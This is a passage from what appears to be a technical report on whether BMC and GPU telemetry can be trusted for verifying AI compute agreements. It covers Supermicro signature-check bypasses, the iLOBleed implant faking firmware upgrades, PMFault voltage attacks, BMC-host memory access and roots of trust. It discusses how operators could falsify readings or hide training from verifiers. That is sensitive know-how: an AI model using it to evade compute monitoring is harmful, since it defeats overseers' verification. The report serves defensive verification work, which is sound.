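The manufacturer's signature also cannot cover settings that have to change in normal use, such as user accounts and alarm limits. It cannot cover a sensor's scaling factor either if that is kept in writable storage.

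Attestation covers the firmware but not the sensor. A faulty or rewired sensor can send a false reading to a BMC running exactly the firmware its maker released. The verifier would then have no evidence that the reading was true, despite having good evidence that the BMC processed it correctly.

### Three rounds of repairs

In a January 2025 *Vulnerability Disclosure*, Supermicro credited Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA with finding the first flaw, CVE-2024-10237. It affected selected boards from several generations and modules that manage a shared chassis. Two memory errors in the image-checking code became public at the same time.

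Binarly, a firmware security company, then found a way to bypass the repair, as well as a similar flaw on boards that used a different version of the check. Supermicro repaired both in September 2025, but Binarly bypassed those repairs too.

| Supermicro's disclosure | Flaw | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CVE-2024-10237 | The BMC could accept an altered image as genuine |
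| September 2025 | CVE-2025-7937 | The January repair was incomplete |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-6198 | Boards with the other version of the check had a similar flaw, which also defeated the root of trust |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12006 | The repair for CVE-2025-7937 was incomplete |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12007 | The repair for CVE-2025-6198 was incomplete |

All five flaws came from one design error: the image under inspection influenced which of its own parts the BMC checked.

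The early repairs restricted what an image could declare about itself, but the BMC still relied on that declaration. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) reports that one repair removed restrictions that an earlier one had added. The January 2026 repairs limit the declaration much more tightly, so nobody can change an important part of the firmware without invalidating the signature. Ivanov reviewed the new code for one board of each type and concluded that the repairs work. They also stop anyone from reinstalling the older, vulnerable releases on those boards.

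Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* records that Supermicro confirmed CVE-2025-12007 eight days after receiving the report and disclosed it 93 days after the report. But customers who installed each update promptly still had a vulnerable signature check for about a year.

For one board, the X12STW-F, Supermicro listed version 01.05.29 as repaired in January 2025, 01.07.03 in September and 01.08.08 the following January. A verifier who accepted either of the first two as proof of a sound signature check would have been wrong.

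### Why the root of trust did not catch the altered firmware

Binarly studied CVE-2025-6198 on the X13SEM-F, a board that Supermicro advertised as having a root of trust for its BMC. The board's update check ran in a protected environment, separate from the BMC's main operating system. This separation did not help because the design error was in the code inside the protected environment.

After the update check failed, the root of trust should have provided a second chance to catch the altered image. But when Binarly installed firmware with a modified Linux kernel on a real board, the kernel ran. According to Ivanov, the root of trust checked only the bootloader at startup, so nothing examined the kernel after the update check.

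A modified BMC kernel matters for telemetry because the kernel contains the sensor drivers, and a false value from a driver reaches every later copy of the reading. Binarly showed that it could run a modified kernel on Supermicro's firmware but did not try to falsify a reading.

Binarly also found that the board accepted older firmware. Supermicro lists protection against such downgrades among the features of its recent server families, but warns that some features do not apply to every product. In earlier work, Binarly had found that the root of trust used test keys to validate parts of the image. Supermicro answered that additional code checked the image with its production keys, but CVE-2025-6198 showed that this check could fail too.

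A verifier therefore needs more than a manufacturer's statement that a server has a root of trust. It needs to know which parts of the firmware the root of trust checks at boot, and whether anyone outside the company has tested it.

### Who could use the flaws

An attacker needs administrative access to the BMC to use any of these flaws. This is the main reason Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* of September 2025 rates their severity at 7.2, compared with 10.0 for the MegaRAC login bypass. An intruder could get that access through a login flaw such as those Moore found. Binarly adds that an attacker could trick an administrator into installing the altered image.

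Altered firmware lets an intruder run any code on the BMC and keep it there after a restart, which ordinary administrative access does not. According to Ivanov, it can also give the intruder lasting control of the host's operating system, so both in-band and out-of-band readings could be at risk.

Supermicro knew of no malicious use of the flaws at the time of any of the three disclosures. In January 2026, CISA recorded no exploitation of CVE-2025-12006. Its assessment is included in the flaw's official record, MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*. MITRE's record for CVE-2025-6198 has the same assessment. Firmware that can falsify its own logs and version number would be hard to detect, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that the flaws haven't been exploited than it would be for an ordinary program.

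An attacker needs administrative access, but that gives an AI verifier little reassurance because a dishonest operator already has it. A signature check is one of the few technical barriers to such an operator running altered firmware on a commercial server. Alex Matrosov, Binarly's chief executive, told SecurityWeek in *Patch Bypassed for Supermicro Vulnerability Allowing BMC Hack* that the findings show "how fragile firmware validation can be". Binarly sells tools for finding such flaws, but its tests on physical hardware support his claim.

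### Supermicro's boards after the January 2026 repairs

Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* of January 2026 lists 39 boards affected by CVE-2025-12006 and 84 products affected by CVE-2025-12007. One of the 84 is the H13DSG-OM, a board for servers with AMD's MI300X AI chips, so the flaws affected AI hardware as well as general-purpose servers. Some models need an intermediate firmware version before the repaired one, which slows updates to a large fleet.

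Ivanov raised two concerns about the final fixes. First, Supermicro still uses the same signing keys, so the vulnerable releases still have valid signatures and only the new restrictions block them. Second, on the X13SEM-F, the new check runs in the BMC's main operating system instead of the protected environment. An intruder with full control of that operating system might be able to skip the check. Ivanov could not tell why Supermicro had put it there.

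Binarly advises owners to install the latest firmware, turn on the root of trust where the hardware has one, and compare each download's hash with the one Supermicro publishes. These steps help an honest operator, but a dishonest one could skip them and tell the verifier that it had followed them.

In June 2026, Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* described another flaw, which could let an administrator permanently compromise the BMC through its email settings. A month later, Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC Security Advisories July 2026* (2026) listed CVE-2026-3821, which lets someone with a valid login run code on the BMC and has a severity score of 8.8. Both flaws are outside the signature check, and they show that firmware can pass a sound check and still be unsafe.

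### Separate root-of-trust chips in NVIDIA's AI systems

A BMC that checks its own firmware may report a false result if it has already been compromised. NVIDIA's recent AI systems avoid this by using a separate chip for the check. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* (2026) describes this check in a GB200 switch tray, the part of a rack that connects its GPUs. The BMC, the host's boot firmware and the switch chips each have an external root of trust, which measures the firmware in the component's flash memory.

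These chips use SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), the same attestation protocol that the Open Compute Project specifies for GPUs. An attestation of the BMC involves four steps:

1. The verifier logs in to the BMC through Redfish and sends a random number.
2. The BMC passes the number to its root-of-trust chip.
3. The chip signs the number together with its firmware measurements, using a private key that only the chip can read.
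4. The BMC returns the result. The verifier checks the signature against NVIDIA's certificates and compares the measurements with the values NVIDIA publishes for that release.

The BMC carries the messages but cannot forge the chip's signature. It could withhold the chip's answer, but the verifier would notice. The random number prevents the BMC from reusing an answer recorded before somebody altered the firmware. In one of NVIDIA's interfaces, the caller can omit the number and let the BMC choose it. A verifier should always supply its own, since a compromised BMC could otherwise choose a number for which it already had a signed answer.

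The verifier also needs to know which chip belongs to which machine, because a dishonest operator might otherwise forward the request to a clean machine and return its answer. NVIDIA's certificates identify a genuine chip, but someone the verifier trusts would have to inspect the hardware and record which server contains it.

NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* explains how to compare the results with the published values. Each root-of-trust chip reports on its own firmware and the component's. NVIDIA signs the reference files and tells verifiers to ignore the measurements that have no reference value. The process depends heavily on NVIDIA, which makes the chips, issues the certificates and decides which measurements to include.

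Some current AI products already include these protections. NVIDIA's release notes for the GB300 NVL72, one of its rack-sized AI systems, list root-of-trust firmware in the BMC's update bundle, and another bundle comes with a signed reference file. Several generations of NVIDIA's network cards also support SPDM attestation, according to the company's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. These documents describe what the hardware can do but don't show how many operators request attestations or check the results.

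Supermicro's support is less clear. Its security page lists remote attestation as a feature but still describes SPDM management as planned for the last quarter of 2024, so a verifier would have to confirm support on each model.

### Caliptra

Outsiders usually cannot inspect the design of a root-of-trust chip. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded Caliptra as an open alternative. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) describes it as a block that manufacturers can build into processors, GPUs and storage drives. Caliptra's specification, hardware design and firmware are public, so a verifier could examine how it measures and signs firmware, although checking that a particular chip follows the public design is much harder.

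Caliptra was still new to the market in late 2025. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* found that the adopters it examined had not announced individual product lines, and expected progress to speed up in 2026. ASPEED's AST2700 BMC chip includes Caliptra, according to the tutorial *AST2700 Enablement Guide*. The chipmaker Axiado says it has also built Caliptra into one of its chips. These examples show that Caliptra is reaching BMC hardware, but they do not establish that many AI servers use it.

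Even with a root of trust, current BMC attestation can confirm a whole firmware image but not a single program within it. BMC firmware ships as one signed image, according to the program for the October 2026 Open Compute Project summit (CHIPS Alliance, 2026). Dhananjay Phadke of Microsoft and Felipe Zimmerle da Nobrega Costa of KonaSense proposed measuring each software package separately and recording it in a public log. This could help a verifier confirm that an operator's custom firmware contained an approved sensor program, even if other packages differed.

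Another proposal at the summit concerned who controls a device's identity. Jeff Andersen of Google and Fabrizio Damato of AMD described how operators and their tenants could use SPDM to install their own certificates, which would be tied to the device's measured state. A similar method might let a verifier install a certificate during an inspection and recognize the same device later. The proposed method currently relies on extensions to SPDM, and its designers hope version 1.5 of the standard will include it.

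### Tests of SPDM and roots of trust

SPDM's performance overhead is unlikely to prevent its use on BMCs. Alves, Albertini and Simplicio (2023), in *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication*, added it to two virtual devices and found that setting up a connection took tens of milliseconds. Encrypting all of a virtual hard drive's traffic slowed long reads and writes by several orders of magnitude, but an attestation involves much less data, and a verifier might request one only at each restart or inspection.

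Security testing is more difficult because a root of trust is also hardware and software that can contain mistakes. NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed Caliptra for Microsoft in *Caliptra Security Assessment* (2023). Google, Microsoft and the engineering organization lowRISC have since expanded the automated tests of Caliptra's hardware for version 2.2. In November 2026, *Mjolnir* used AI agents to search for flaws in open root-of-trust projects, including Caliptra and OpenTitan, another open design. Both defenders and attackers can run this kind of search because the code is public. A flaw in the permanent startup code would be especially serious because the maker cannot replace that code with a firmware update.

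## The iLOBleed implant in HPE servers

On December 28, 2021, Amnpardaz, a security company in Tehran, reported that it had found a firmware implant, which is malicious code stored in a device's firmware, in the HPE iLO 4 BMCs of servers that organizations were using. It named the implant iLOBleed. The implant blocked firmware updates while displaying messages that they had succeeded, and the attackers used it to erase disks. It is the clearest public case of a BMC displaying false information to administrators.

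Amnpardaz had come across the implant in several incidents since 2020, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*. The victims were organizations in Iran.

### The simulated upgrade

IT World Canada reported that the attackers added their own module to the iLO firmware and changed several of HPE's modules. Because the code was in the BMC's flash chip, reinstalling the server's operating system did not remove it.

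A firmware upgrade could have removed the implant, so the attackers also changed the upgrade routine. When an administrator tried to install a new version, the altered routine left the old firmware in place and simulated an upgrade. SecurityWeek's *Sophisticated iLOBleed Rootkit Targets HP Servers* quotes Amnpardaz as saying that it produced "all the right messages and logs". It also displayed the new version's number in the web console and elsewhere. An administrator could have checked the upgrade messages, the log and the version number and found that all three agreed, because the same altered firmware had produced them.

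The attackers set the implant to erase the server's disks at intervals, so an owner who restored a server could lose its data again. Amnpardaz thought the attackers were trying to cover their tracks, but called erasing the disks "a blatant mistake" because destroying data makes people look for the cause. An implant that only monitored the server, or only changed what the BMC reported, might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

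### How the login page exposed it

HPE redesigned the iLO login page between versions 2.30 and 2.55. The old page had a blue picture and the new one a black and white picture, according to Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security*. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* reproduces Amnpardaz's comparison, in which the attackers had changed an infected controller's version number to 2.55 but left the 2.30 login page in place.

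Amnpardaz warned that the attackers could easily correct this. Copying the new page into the implant would remove the clue, so the test works only against attackers who made the same mistake.

A better test is to compare the firmware in the flash chip with HPE's original, but HPE gave its customers no normal way to read the firmware from the controller. Amnpardaz's researchers read it by exploiting known flaws in older iLO versions, and they published hashes of clean and infected firmware. Amnpardaz then released a scanner that uses the same method. Critical Insight advised owners not to run it, partly because it might violate their warranty, and suggested asking HPE for help instead. A verifier with the same problem would have had to break into a BMC to inspect it, or open the server and read the chip with separate equipment.

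### Why a BMC's report about itself is weak evidence

A version number is evidence that a BMC is clean only if an infected BMC would be less likely to report it. Suppose a verifier believes that 2% of a fleet's BMCs have an implant like iLOBleed. The operator updates the fleet, and every BMC reports the new version. Clean controllers would do this, but so would infected ones, and the verifier's estimate becomes

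P(infected, given the new version number) = (0.02 × 1) ÷ (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 1) = 0.02

which is what it was before the update. The login page was useful because infected and clean controllers differed there.

Critical Insight points out that an implant could also change or erase an iLO's log of hardware events, and recommends copying BMC logs to a central collector as they arrive. An intruder on the BMC could not then rewrite the copies made before the infection, but the collector would still accept any false entries the BMC sent afterwards, including one for an upgrade that never happened.

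The problem also affects attempts to measure how many owners have patched their servers. DIVD, a Dutch organization that looks for vulnerable systems and warns their owners, scanned the internet for iLO controllers after Amnpardaz's announcement. It found 8,315 addresses with vulnerable systems on January 1, 2022 and 281 on February 15 (Janssen, 2022, *Report DIVD-2021-00039*), a fall of about 97%. Many owners probably updated or disconnected their controllers after DIVD's warnings. But a remote scan usually relies on the version the controller displays, so an iLO with the implant could have shown a patched version and dropped out of the count.

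Eclypsium's search on Shodan found 7,799 iLO controllers on the open internet, 5,126 of them running iLO 4. Like DIVD's two figures, these are not counts of infections.

### Reliance on Amnpardaz's account

Nearly everything known about iLOBleed comes from Amnpardaz. The company did not name the victims or say how many there were. It did not identify the attackers either, but inferred from the cost of such an operation that they were a well-resourced group of the kind states often sponsor. SecurityWeek noted that people suspect the United States and Israel of earlier cyberattacks on Iran, but gave no evidence that either was behind this one.

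How the attackers got in is also unknown. They may have exploited an old iLO flaw over the network, or first taken over a host and reached its BMC from there. Amnpardaz stressed that the second route works even if the iLO network cable is unplugged. Owners also cannot turn an iLO off completely.

Amnpardaz has a commercial reason to publicize iLOBleed. It makes the Padvish antivirus software, and Padvish's *HP iLO Security* promotes the scanner and calls the discovery "a major breakthrough". But there are good reasons to believe the core of its account. Other researchers could check the published hashes, and the scanner is open source. HPE responded to the report by directing customers to a repair and did not dispute that the implant existed.

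Earlier laboratory work also supports the claim that someone could build iLOBleed, but it cannot confirm what happened on the Iranian servers. In *Subverting your server through its BMC*, Gazet, Perigaud and Czarny (2018) found a critical flaw in iLO 4's web server that let an outsider bypass the login and run code. They then studied the update mechanism to see how an attacker could persist in the firmware. *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC* describes a backdoor that hides in a BMC's operating system and survives firmware updates.

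### HPE's repair and the risk of downgrades

HPE told The Hacker News that the attackers had exploited a flaw it disclosed and fixed in 2017 (*HP Rootkit Data Wiping Attacks*, 2021). Its notice to customers, which BugZero (2022) reproduces, identifies the flaw as CVE-2017-12542 and lists iLO 2, iLO 3 and iLO 5 as unaffected. Moore calls it the most exploited iLO flaw. By HPE's account, customers who had installed the 2017 update or moved to iLO 5 were not vulnerable to the flaw.

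In an HPE forum thread, *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a participant who said they worked for Amnpardaz disagreed. They wrote that the attacks had affected the firmware of fully patched servers from four generations, G7 to G10, although Amnpardaz had found the iLOBleed implant itself only in iLO 4. They said a patched server might not be safe. An implant already there would have faked the installation of the patch, and an intruder could infect a clean server by first putting back an older, vulnerable release, because HPE's servers accepted downgrades. G10 servers, which use iLO 5, had a setting to refuse older firmware, but HPE shipped them with it turned off.

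Eclypsium likewise argued that some iLO 5 systems could be exposed if they allowed downgrades, even though iLO 5, unlike iLO 4, has a hardware root of trust. It pointed to two flaws from 2018. *HPE iLO5 Firmware Security* (2021) describes one as a bypass of the signature check on updates and the other as a bypass of iLO 5's secure boot. Hulshof, in *DIVD-2021-00039*, also treats the newest iLO firmware as vulnerable through downgrades, but this seems to repeat Amnpardaz's warning and may not be a separate finding.

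HPE and Eclypsium can both be right, because HPE was describing one flaw that did not affect iLO 5, while Eclypsium described other ways to put an implant on an iLO 5 controller that still accepted old firmware. There is much less evidence that anyone did so. The forum post refers to affected G10 servers but gives no details, and it places the implant only in iLO 4.

HPE's advice to install the 2017 update was sound for a clean controller, but on an infected one the update would have appeared to work without changing anything. Owners needed to check the firmware first, and the forum participant said that there was no trusted way to do so.

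iLO 4 belongs to HPE's Gen8 and Gen9 servers, so iLOBleed is unlikely to be a direct threat to a new AI cluster. But old controllers stay in service for a long time. In his 2026 study, Moore captured administrator password codes from about 14,600 HPE controllers, and 7,816 of them, more than half, were iLO 4.

### Other attacks through BMCs

In April 2018, owners of internet-connected iLO 4 controllers began to find a ransom demand on the login screen. The attackers claimed to have encrypted the server's disks and asked for 2 bitcoins. SC Media's *HPE iLO 4 remote management interfaces targeted with ransomware* reported that it was unclear whether the disks were encrypted. The demand lacked the code that ransom notes usually include to identify a victim's machine, so researchers suspected that the attackers might only be wiping disks or distracting attention from something else. Eclypsium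 later saw signs of ransomware on the login screens of 44 of the controllers in its search.

The JungleSec ransomware appeared that November. Attackers entered Linux servers through IPMI, used their remote control to gain full rights on the host, and encrypted its files. They asked for 0.3 bitcoin, and many victims who paid never heard back. Paganini (2018), in *Hackers infect Linux servers with JungleSec Ransomware via IPMI Remote console*, attributes the account of the break-ins to two victims who spoke to the news site BleepingComputer. One had left the factory password in place. The other had disabled the administrator account, so the attackers may have used a software flaw. Neither victim described altered BMC firmware, and the attackers would not have needed to alter it once they had a login.

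A hacking group called PLATINUM used a related technology, Intel's AMT, which gives administrators out-of-band access to laptops as well as servers. Eclypsium describes how the group sent commands to its malware over AMT so that the host's firewall would not block them.

Researchers whose internet scan became public in July 2026 found ransom notes on some exposed BMCs, according to a security vendor's article, *24,000 Data Center Servers Sit Wide Open* (2026). Attackers may have left the notes years earlier.

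### Falsified sensor readings

None of these accounts mentions a false power, temperature or fan reading. Moore's list of evidence that attackers have exploited BMCs includes iLOBleed and the MegaRAC login bypass, but no case of false sensor data. These sources cover the best-known attacks and are far from a complete survey of incidents, so an unreported or obscure case may exist.

The extortionists had little use for false readings, and iLOBleed's operators mainly needed to keep their implant from being overwritten. An intruder secretly mining cryptocurrency on someone else's servers would have more reason to hide the extra power use and heat, as would an AI operator running chips it had promised to leave idle.

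iLOBleed shows that altered BMC firmware can deceive administrators on working servers about its version and update history. The step from there to sensors looks short in one respect. Whoever can change the modules that report a version number may well be able to change the ones that report temperature, and some other BMC firmware, such as OpenBMC, even has built-in functions for setting a sensor's value.

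A power reading, however, is harder to fake convincingly than a version number. The version number only had to match the one the administrator expected, and then it could stay the same for months. A power reading has to rise and fall with the server's declared work, agree with the temperatures and fan speeds reported beside it, and, when added to other servers' readings, come close to the facility meter's total. The attackers behind iLOBleed did not have to meet these requirements, and they still left the wrong picture on the login page.

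## PMFault and the controller's reach into the host

The attackers behind iLOBleed used a BMC to erase the host's disks. A verifier who uses in-band readings to check a BMC therefore needs to know whether a compromised BMC can also change what the host's operating system reports. Researchers have found ways for a BMC to control the host's power, memory and startup, and ways for the host to take over the BMC. How well each works depends on the server model.

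Chen and Oswald (2023), in *PMFault*, used the management path to a processor's voltage regulator to disturb its calculations. They also destroyed two processors.

### Two ways to set a processor's voltage

The processor requests a voltage over a dedicated connection, and a regulator on the motherboard supplies it. Many server regulators also accept commands over PMBus, the same bus that BMCs use to read power devices, and those commands can override the processor's request.

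Chen and Oswald did most of their work on a Supermicro X11SSL-CF board with an Intel Xeon processor. The board's default wiring connected the regulator to the BMC. Two jumpers (small removable connectors) could break that connection, but the board's manual did not mention them.

The attack required administrator rights on the host's operating system, but no BMC password or physical access. Programs on the host could send commands to the BMC without logging in, and the BMC could forward them to devices on the bus. The board also accepted altered BMC firmware because it did not check for a signature, so someone with a BMC login could carry out the same attack over the network.

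The researchers first tried to change the voltage directly from the host, but the host's processor halted partway through. The BMC has its own processor, so it kept running and could adjust the voltage while the host worked.

### Faulty calculations and destroyed processors

The first target was Intel SGX, a processor feature that runs code in a protected area called an enclave, which even the host's administrator should not be able to read or change. A processor makes occasional errors when its voltage is too low, so Chen and Oswald lowered the voltage while a test program in an enclave produced RSA signatures. The program calculated each signature in two parts, one for each of two secret prime numbers. If an error affects only one part, an attacker can work out the private key from the faulty signature.

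They ran 253 tests in 545 minutes. Errors occurred in 194 of them, and 66 revealed the key, or one about every eight minutes.

PMFault matters to a verifier who asks an operator to collect GPU readings in a protected program that signs them. An intruder who extracted the signing key could produce valid signatures on false readings. Chen and Oswald did not try this, and the key they recovered belonged to a test program. But SGX's attestation would not have revealed the attack, because it does not cover the BMC's firmware. Intel had stopped earlier voltage attacks by disabling a voltage control inside the processor, but the path through the BMC does not use that control.

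In the second experiment, the researchers raised the voltage. The regulator supplied about 2.84 volts for roughly a millisecond, exceeding the processor's specified maximum of 1.52 volts. Two such surges left the server unable to start. The researchers destroyed a second, identical processor in the same way, then stopped for environmental and financial reasons.

### Other boards and the makers' responses

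| Board | Result |
|---|---|
| Supermicro X11SSL-CF | Revealed keys and lost two processors |
| Supermicro X11SPG-TF and X11SSE-F | Crashed at low voltage |
| ASRock E3C246D4I-2T | Lost power to the processor |
| Supermicro X12DPi-NT6 | Blocked the attacks |

The X11SPG-TF and X11SSE-F belonged to a third party, so the researchers did not attempt destructive tests on them. On the ASRock board, they lacked documentation for the regulator and could not set a precise voltage. But they could switch the regulator off from the host. To recover the server, an administrator then had to cut its mains power by hand.

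Chen and Oswald reported the problem to Supermicro and Intel in spring 2022. Supermicro confirmed it, began looking into fixes for its 11th-generation boards, and supplied the X12DPi-NT6 for testing. That board already had protections: the BMC checked firmware signatures, it filtered commands to the bus, and the host's processor had no direct connection to the regulator. Intel found that its server boards were not vulnerable and did not comment on the effect on SGX.

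The researchers believe the attack affects all of Supermicro's 11th-generation systems. For the longer term, they recommend regulators with a voltage limit built into the hardware, because a signature check helps only until someone finds another way to the bus. Supermicro later had to fix flaws in its signature checks that affected at least one 12th-generation board, which supports this advice.

### Management commands that control the processor

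Many other servers have the kind of function that Chen and Oswald used. Moore catalogued 1,498 entries for IPMI commands that affect the host, from 19 vendors and 34 product generations. Of these, 252 give direct access to the host's chips, memory or firmware. Seventeen of the 19 vendors have a command that forwards messages to devices on the board, such as power supplies and memory modules. A server with such a command is not necessarily vulnerable to PMFault, because the attack also depends on the wiring and on any filter.

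On servers with AMD processors, firmware from six vendors includes a command that can change the processor's power limit and performance state. The firmware assigns this command to the user privilege level, the same level as reading sensors. If the BMC enforces only that level, an account meant only for collecting telemetry could also slow down the processor.

Lowering a power limit changes how much power the host uses, so the in-band and out-of-band readings could both fall and still be accurate. To make the host report a false value, an intruder has to change the host's software, either in memory or when the server starts.

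### Access to the host's memory

Network cards and other devices can use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write a server's memory without going through its main processor. A BMC with DMA could copy data from the host's programs or change the programs as they run.

The strongest evidence that a controller can reach into its host comes from HPE's iLO 4. This controller connects directly to PCI Express, the fast link that also serves GPUs and network cards. In 2018, Gazet and colleagues showed that an intruder on the controller could use direct memory access (DMA) to gain the highest privileges on the host.

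Synacktiv's *Using your BMC as a DMA device* describes a later demonstration with altered iLO 4 firmware. In 2 minutes and 38 seconds, a tool searched the memory of a running Linux host, found the kernel, and inserted new code into it. Code in the kernel can change almost anything the operating system reports.

In *Defeating NotPetya from your iLO4* (2019), Czarny, Gazet and Guinet describe experiments in which they used the same access to reverse the NotPetya malware's encryption of a host. They also note that iLO 5 chips have the hardware feature that makes DMA possible. A verifier could in principle use such a feature to inspect a host without relying on its operating system, but the operator would have to accept that the verifier could read all its data.

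In May 2017, HPE fixed the login flaw used in the 2018 work. Of the 3,788 iLO 4 controllers that Gazet and colleagues found on the internet in January 2018, only about a third ran a fixed version. The fix left the DMA feature in place, so an attacker who found another way into the firmware could use it again.

The evidence that a Dell BMC can read its host's memory is much weaker than some later accounts suggest. Moore's slides list work by Nicolas Iooss as a case of this, but Iooss (2019), in *iDRACKAR, integrated Dell Remote Access Controller's Kind Approach to the RAM*, found no way to do it on the iDRAC 8 of a PowerEdge R730 server. He examined components including the BMC's virtual USB devices, its graphics connection and a hidden PCI Express device. In the slides for his talk, *iDRACKAR* (2019), he called it "probable" that an intruder could use one microcontroller for DMA, but he did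 not demonstrate it. He also expected many of his findings not to apply to iDRAC 9, which has a different processor.

### Control through the host's startup

A BMC can change the host's software without DMA. On Dell servers, the BMC presents virtual disks to the host during host startup, and the host runs programs from them before it loads an operating system. According to Moore, this is part of Dell's design, and an intruder who controls the BMC could choose what those disks contain. NVIDIA notes that BMCs can also change the host's boot firmware settings.

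This route usually requires a restart, which would interrupt a training job and leave a gap in the power record. A verifier might therefore notice if an outsider used it, but an operator could wait for scheduled maintenance.

### How far Moore got

In August 2026, Moore rated seven products on five stages of an attack:

1. opening a session without a password
2. rising from a low privilege level to administrator
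3. gaining full control of the BMC's operating system
4. installing altered firmware
5. moving from the firmware to the host

The products were HPE's iLO 4, three generations of Supermicro boards, H3C's HDM3, Dell's iDRAC 10 and NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors. Moore found the fourth stage hard and the fifth harder, and he did not establish every stage on every product.

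In the slides for his second talk, Moore described his goals as "Mostly Complete (if spotty)". Running code on the host was easy on HPE servers, because HPE's driver for host-BMC communication gives access to the host's memory. On servers with ASPEED BMC chips, including the Supermicro boards, he called DMA "very close" but still in progress.

On the AST2400 and AST2500, DMA can reach only the first 4 gibibytes of the host's memory, or about 0.2% of the total on a server with 2 tebibytes. The newer AST2600 makes ordinary DMA harder to start. It also has another connection that can write to the host's memory at much higher addresses but cannot read from it, so an intruder using it would have to change data without seeing it first.

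### Protections for the host's memory

The main hardware protection is an IOMMU (Intel's version is called VT-d), which checks each DMA request against a table of permitted memory areas and blocks any request outside them. The host's software fills in the table. With this protection, a BMC could still exchange data with its driver but could not reach the rest of memory.

The IOMMU protects host memory from the BMC only if it is on and its table strictly limits the memory the BMC can reach. Moore warns that some virtualized servers give the BMC access to virtual machines' memory. He also describes ways to boot a Supermicro host with the IOMMU off by changing its boot configuration from the BMC. An intruder who can do this could remove the protection before using DMA.

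A dishonest operator could turn the IOMMU off, so a verifier who relied on it would need evidence of the host's boot settings as well as its BMC firmware.

### Pantsdown

The host can also control the BMC. In January 2019, researchers disclosed a flaw, which they nicknamed Pantsdown, in ASPEED's AST2400 and AST2500 chips. *CVE-2019-6260* (2019), a technical account of the flaw, credits Andrew Jeffery and four others with finding it.

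The cause was a set of hardware bridges between the host and the BMC's memory. ASPEED had included them so that engineers could recover a BMC during development or a host could run BMC hardware that had no firmware of its own. Several were on by default when the chip powered up, and many manufacturers' firmware left them on.

Anyone with administrator rights on the host could use the bridges to read and write the BMC's memory without a BMC login. They could copy or replace the firmware, change the administrator's password in memory, or disable the BMC until someone cut the mains power. The flaw affected OpenBMC as well as firmware from AMI and Supermicro, and the researchers observed it on servers with x86 and IBM POWER processors. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-6260* (2019), a Spanish government record of the flaw, gives it a severity score of 9.8.

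The danger is greatest where companies rent out whole servers. A customer normally has full control of the host but should have no control of the BMC. With Pantsdown, a customer could infect the BMC and return the server with the implant still in place for the next customer.

Firmware can switch the bridges off. On one bridge, however, the obvious setting blocked only writes, so the host could still read the BMC's memory. Closing the bridge completely also disabled some legitimate functions. OpenBMC therefore left each server's developers to decide whether to apply the fix. Supermicro told customers in *Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Security Vulnerabilities* that it was working with ASPEED on fixes.

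Moore says affected chips continued to ship for years. In later slides, he adds the AST2600 to the chips that ship with bridges enabled, and warns that an intruder may be able to undo the settings that disable them. A verifier therefore can't assume that a newer chip fixes the problem.

On some servers, the host can control the BMC without exploiting a flaw. HPE's iLO automatically logs in programs that run with full rights on the host and gives them administrator access. OpenBMC has an optional filter that restricts what the host can request, and Lenovo lets owners lower the host's privilege level. Some companies that rent out whole servers turn off the host's connection to the BMC, as Moore advises. This also stops legitimate monitoring programs on the host from reading the BMC's sensors.

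### Why in-band and out-of-band readings are not independent

*The Unbearable Lightness of BMC* gave practical examples in 2018 of moving from the host to the BMC and from the BMC to the host. On a server where both moves work, an intruder who starts on either the host or the BMC can eventually change the readings from both.

Suppose an intruder has a 5% chance of breaking into a server's host and, separately, a 5% chance of breaking into its BMC. If neither gave access to the other, the chance of controlling both would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If control of one led to control of the other half the time, the chance would be

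0.0025 + 0.5 × (0.0475 + 0.0475) = 0.05

or 5%, which is 20 times as high. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Moving from the BMC into a running host's memory is well established on iLO 4 but uncertain on many other controllers. Moving from the host to the BMC is often easier, requiring only administrator rights and an ordinary product feature, so a verifier should be especially cautious about using BMC readings to check a host it distrusts.

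### Current AI servers and NVML

The public evidence on current AI servers is incomplete. The seven products Moore covers include recent hardware, such as Supermicro's X14 boards and the BlueField-3. They also include Supermicro's H13 generation, which has a board for AMD's MI300X AI chips, but Moore found DMA from the BMC harder on H13. None of the seven is a complete NVIDIA AI system such as the GB200. His findings about AMD processor commands do not apply to the GB200, because its host processors are NVIDIA's own.

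AI servers also contain many GPUs and network cards that communicate with the BMC over MCTP. Moore found that the BMC accepts a component's description of itself without authenticating the component, and that some of the code that processes these messages has memory errors. A compromised network card could therefore give an attacker another way into the BMC, even if the host were not compromised. SPDM attestation could help identify such a component, but only if the operator or verifier uses it.

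None of this research shows a BMC altering the values NVML reports. Synacktiv's demonstration comes closest, because code in the host's kernel could change a GPU reading between the driver and a monitoring program. But Synacktiv used an older HPE server and did not test GPU telemetry. On a current AI server, an attacker would still have to get from the BMC into the host and then change NVIDIA's driver or library without disrupting the GPUs' work.

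A BMC can also reduce the power draw that NVML reports by lowering a GPU's power limit, but the reading would be accurate and the GPU would run more slowly. An operator who wanted to hide a training job running at full speed would need to falsify the reading.

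## AI training detectors that rely on GPU readings

An agreement might let a developer serve a finished model to customers, which is inference, but forbid it to train a new one. A high power reading alone cannot distinguish training from inference, so researchers have built detectors that look for patterns in GPU readings. Some detectors use NVML readings, which NVIDIA GPUs already provide and which can be collected without slowing the work. Others use the verifier's own equipment, which is harder to install but does not require trusting the server's reports.

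### Nine readings a second

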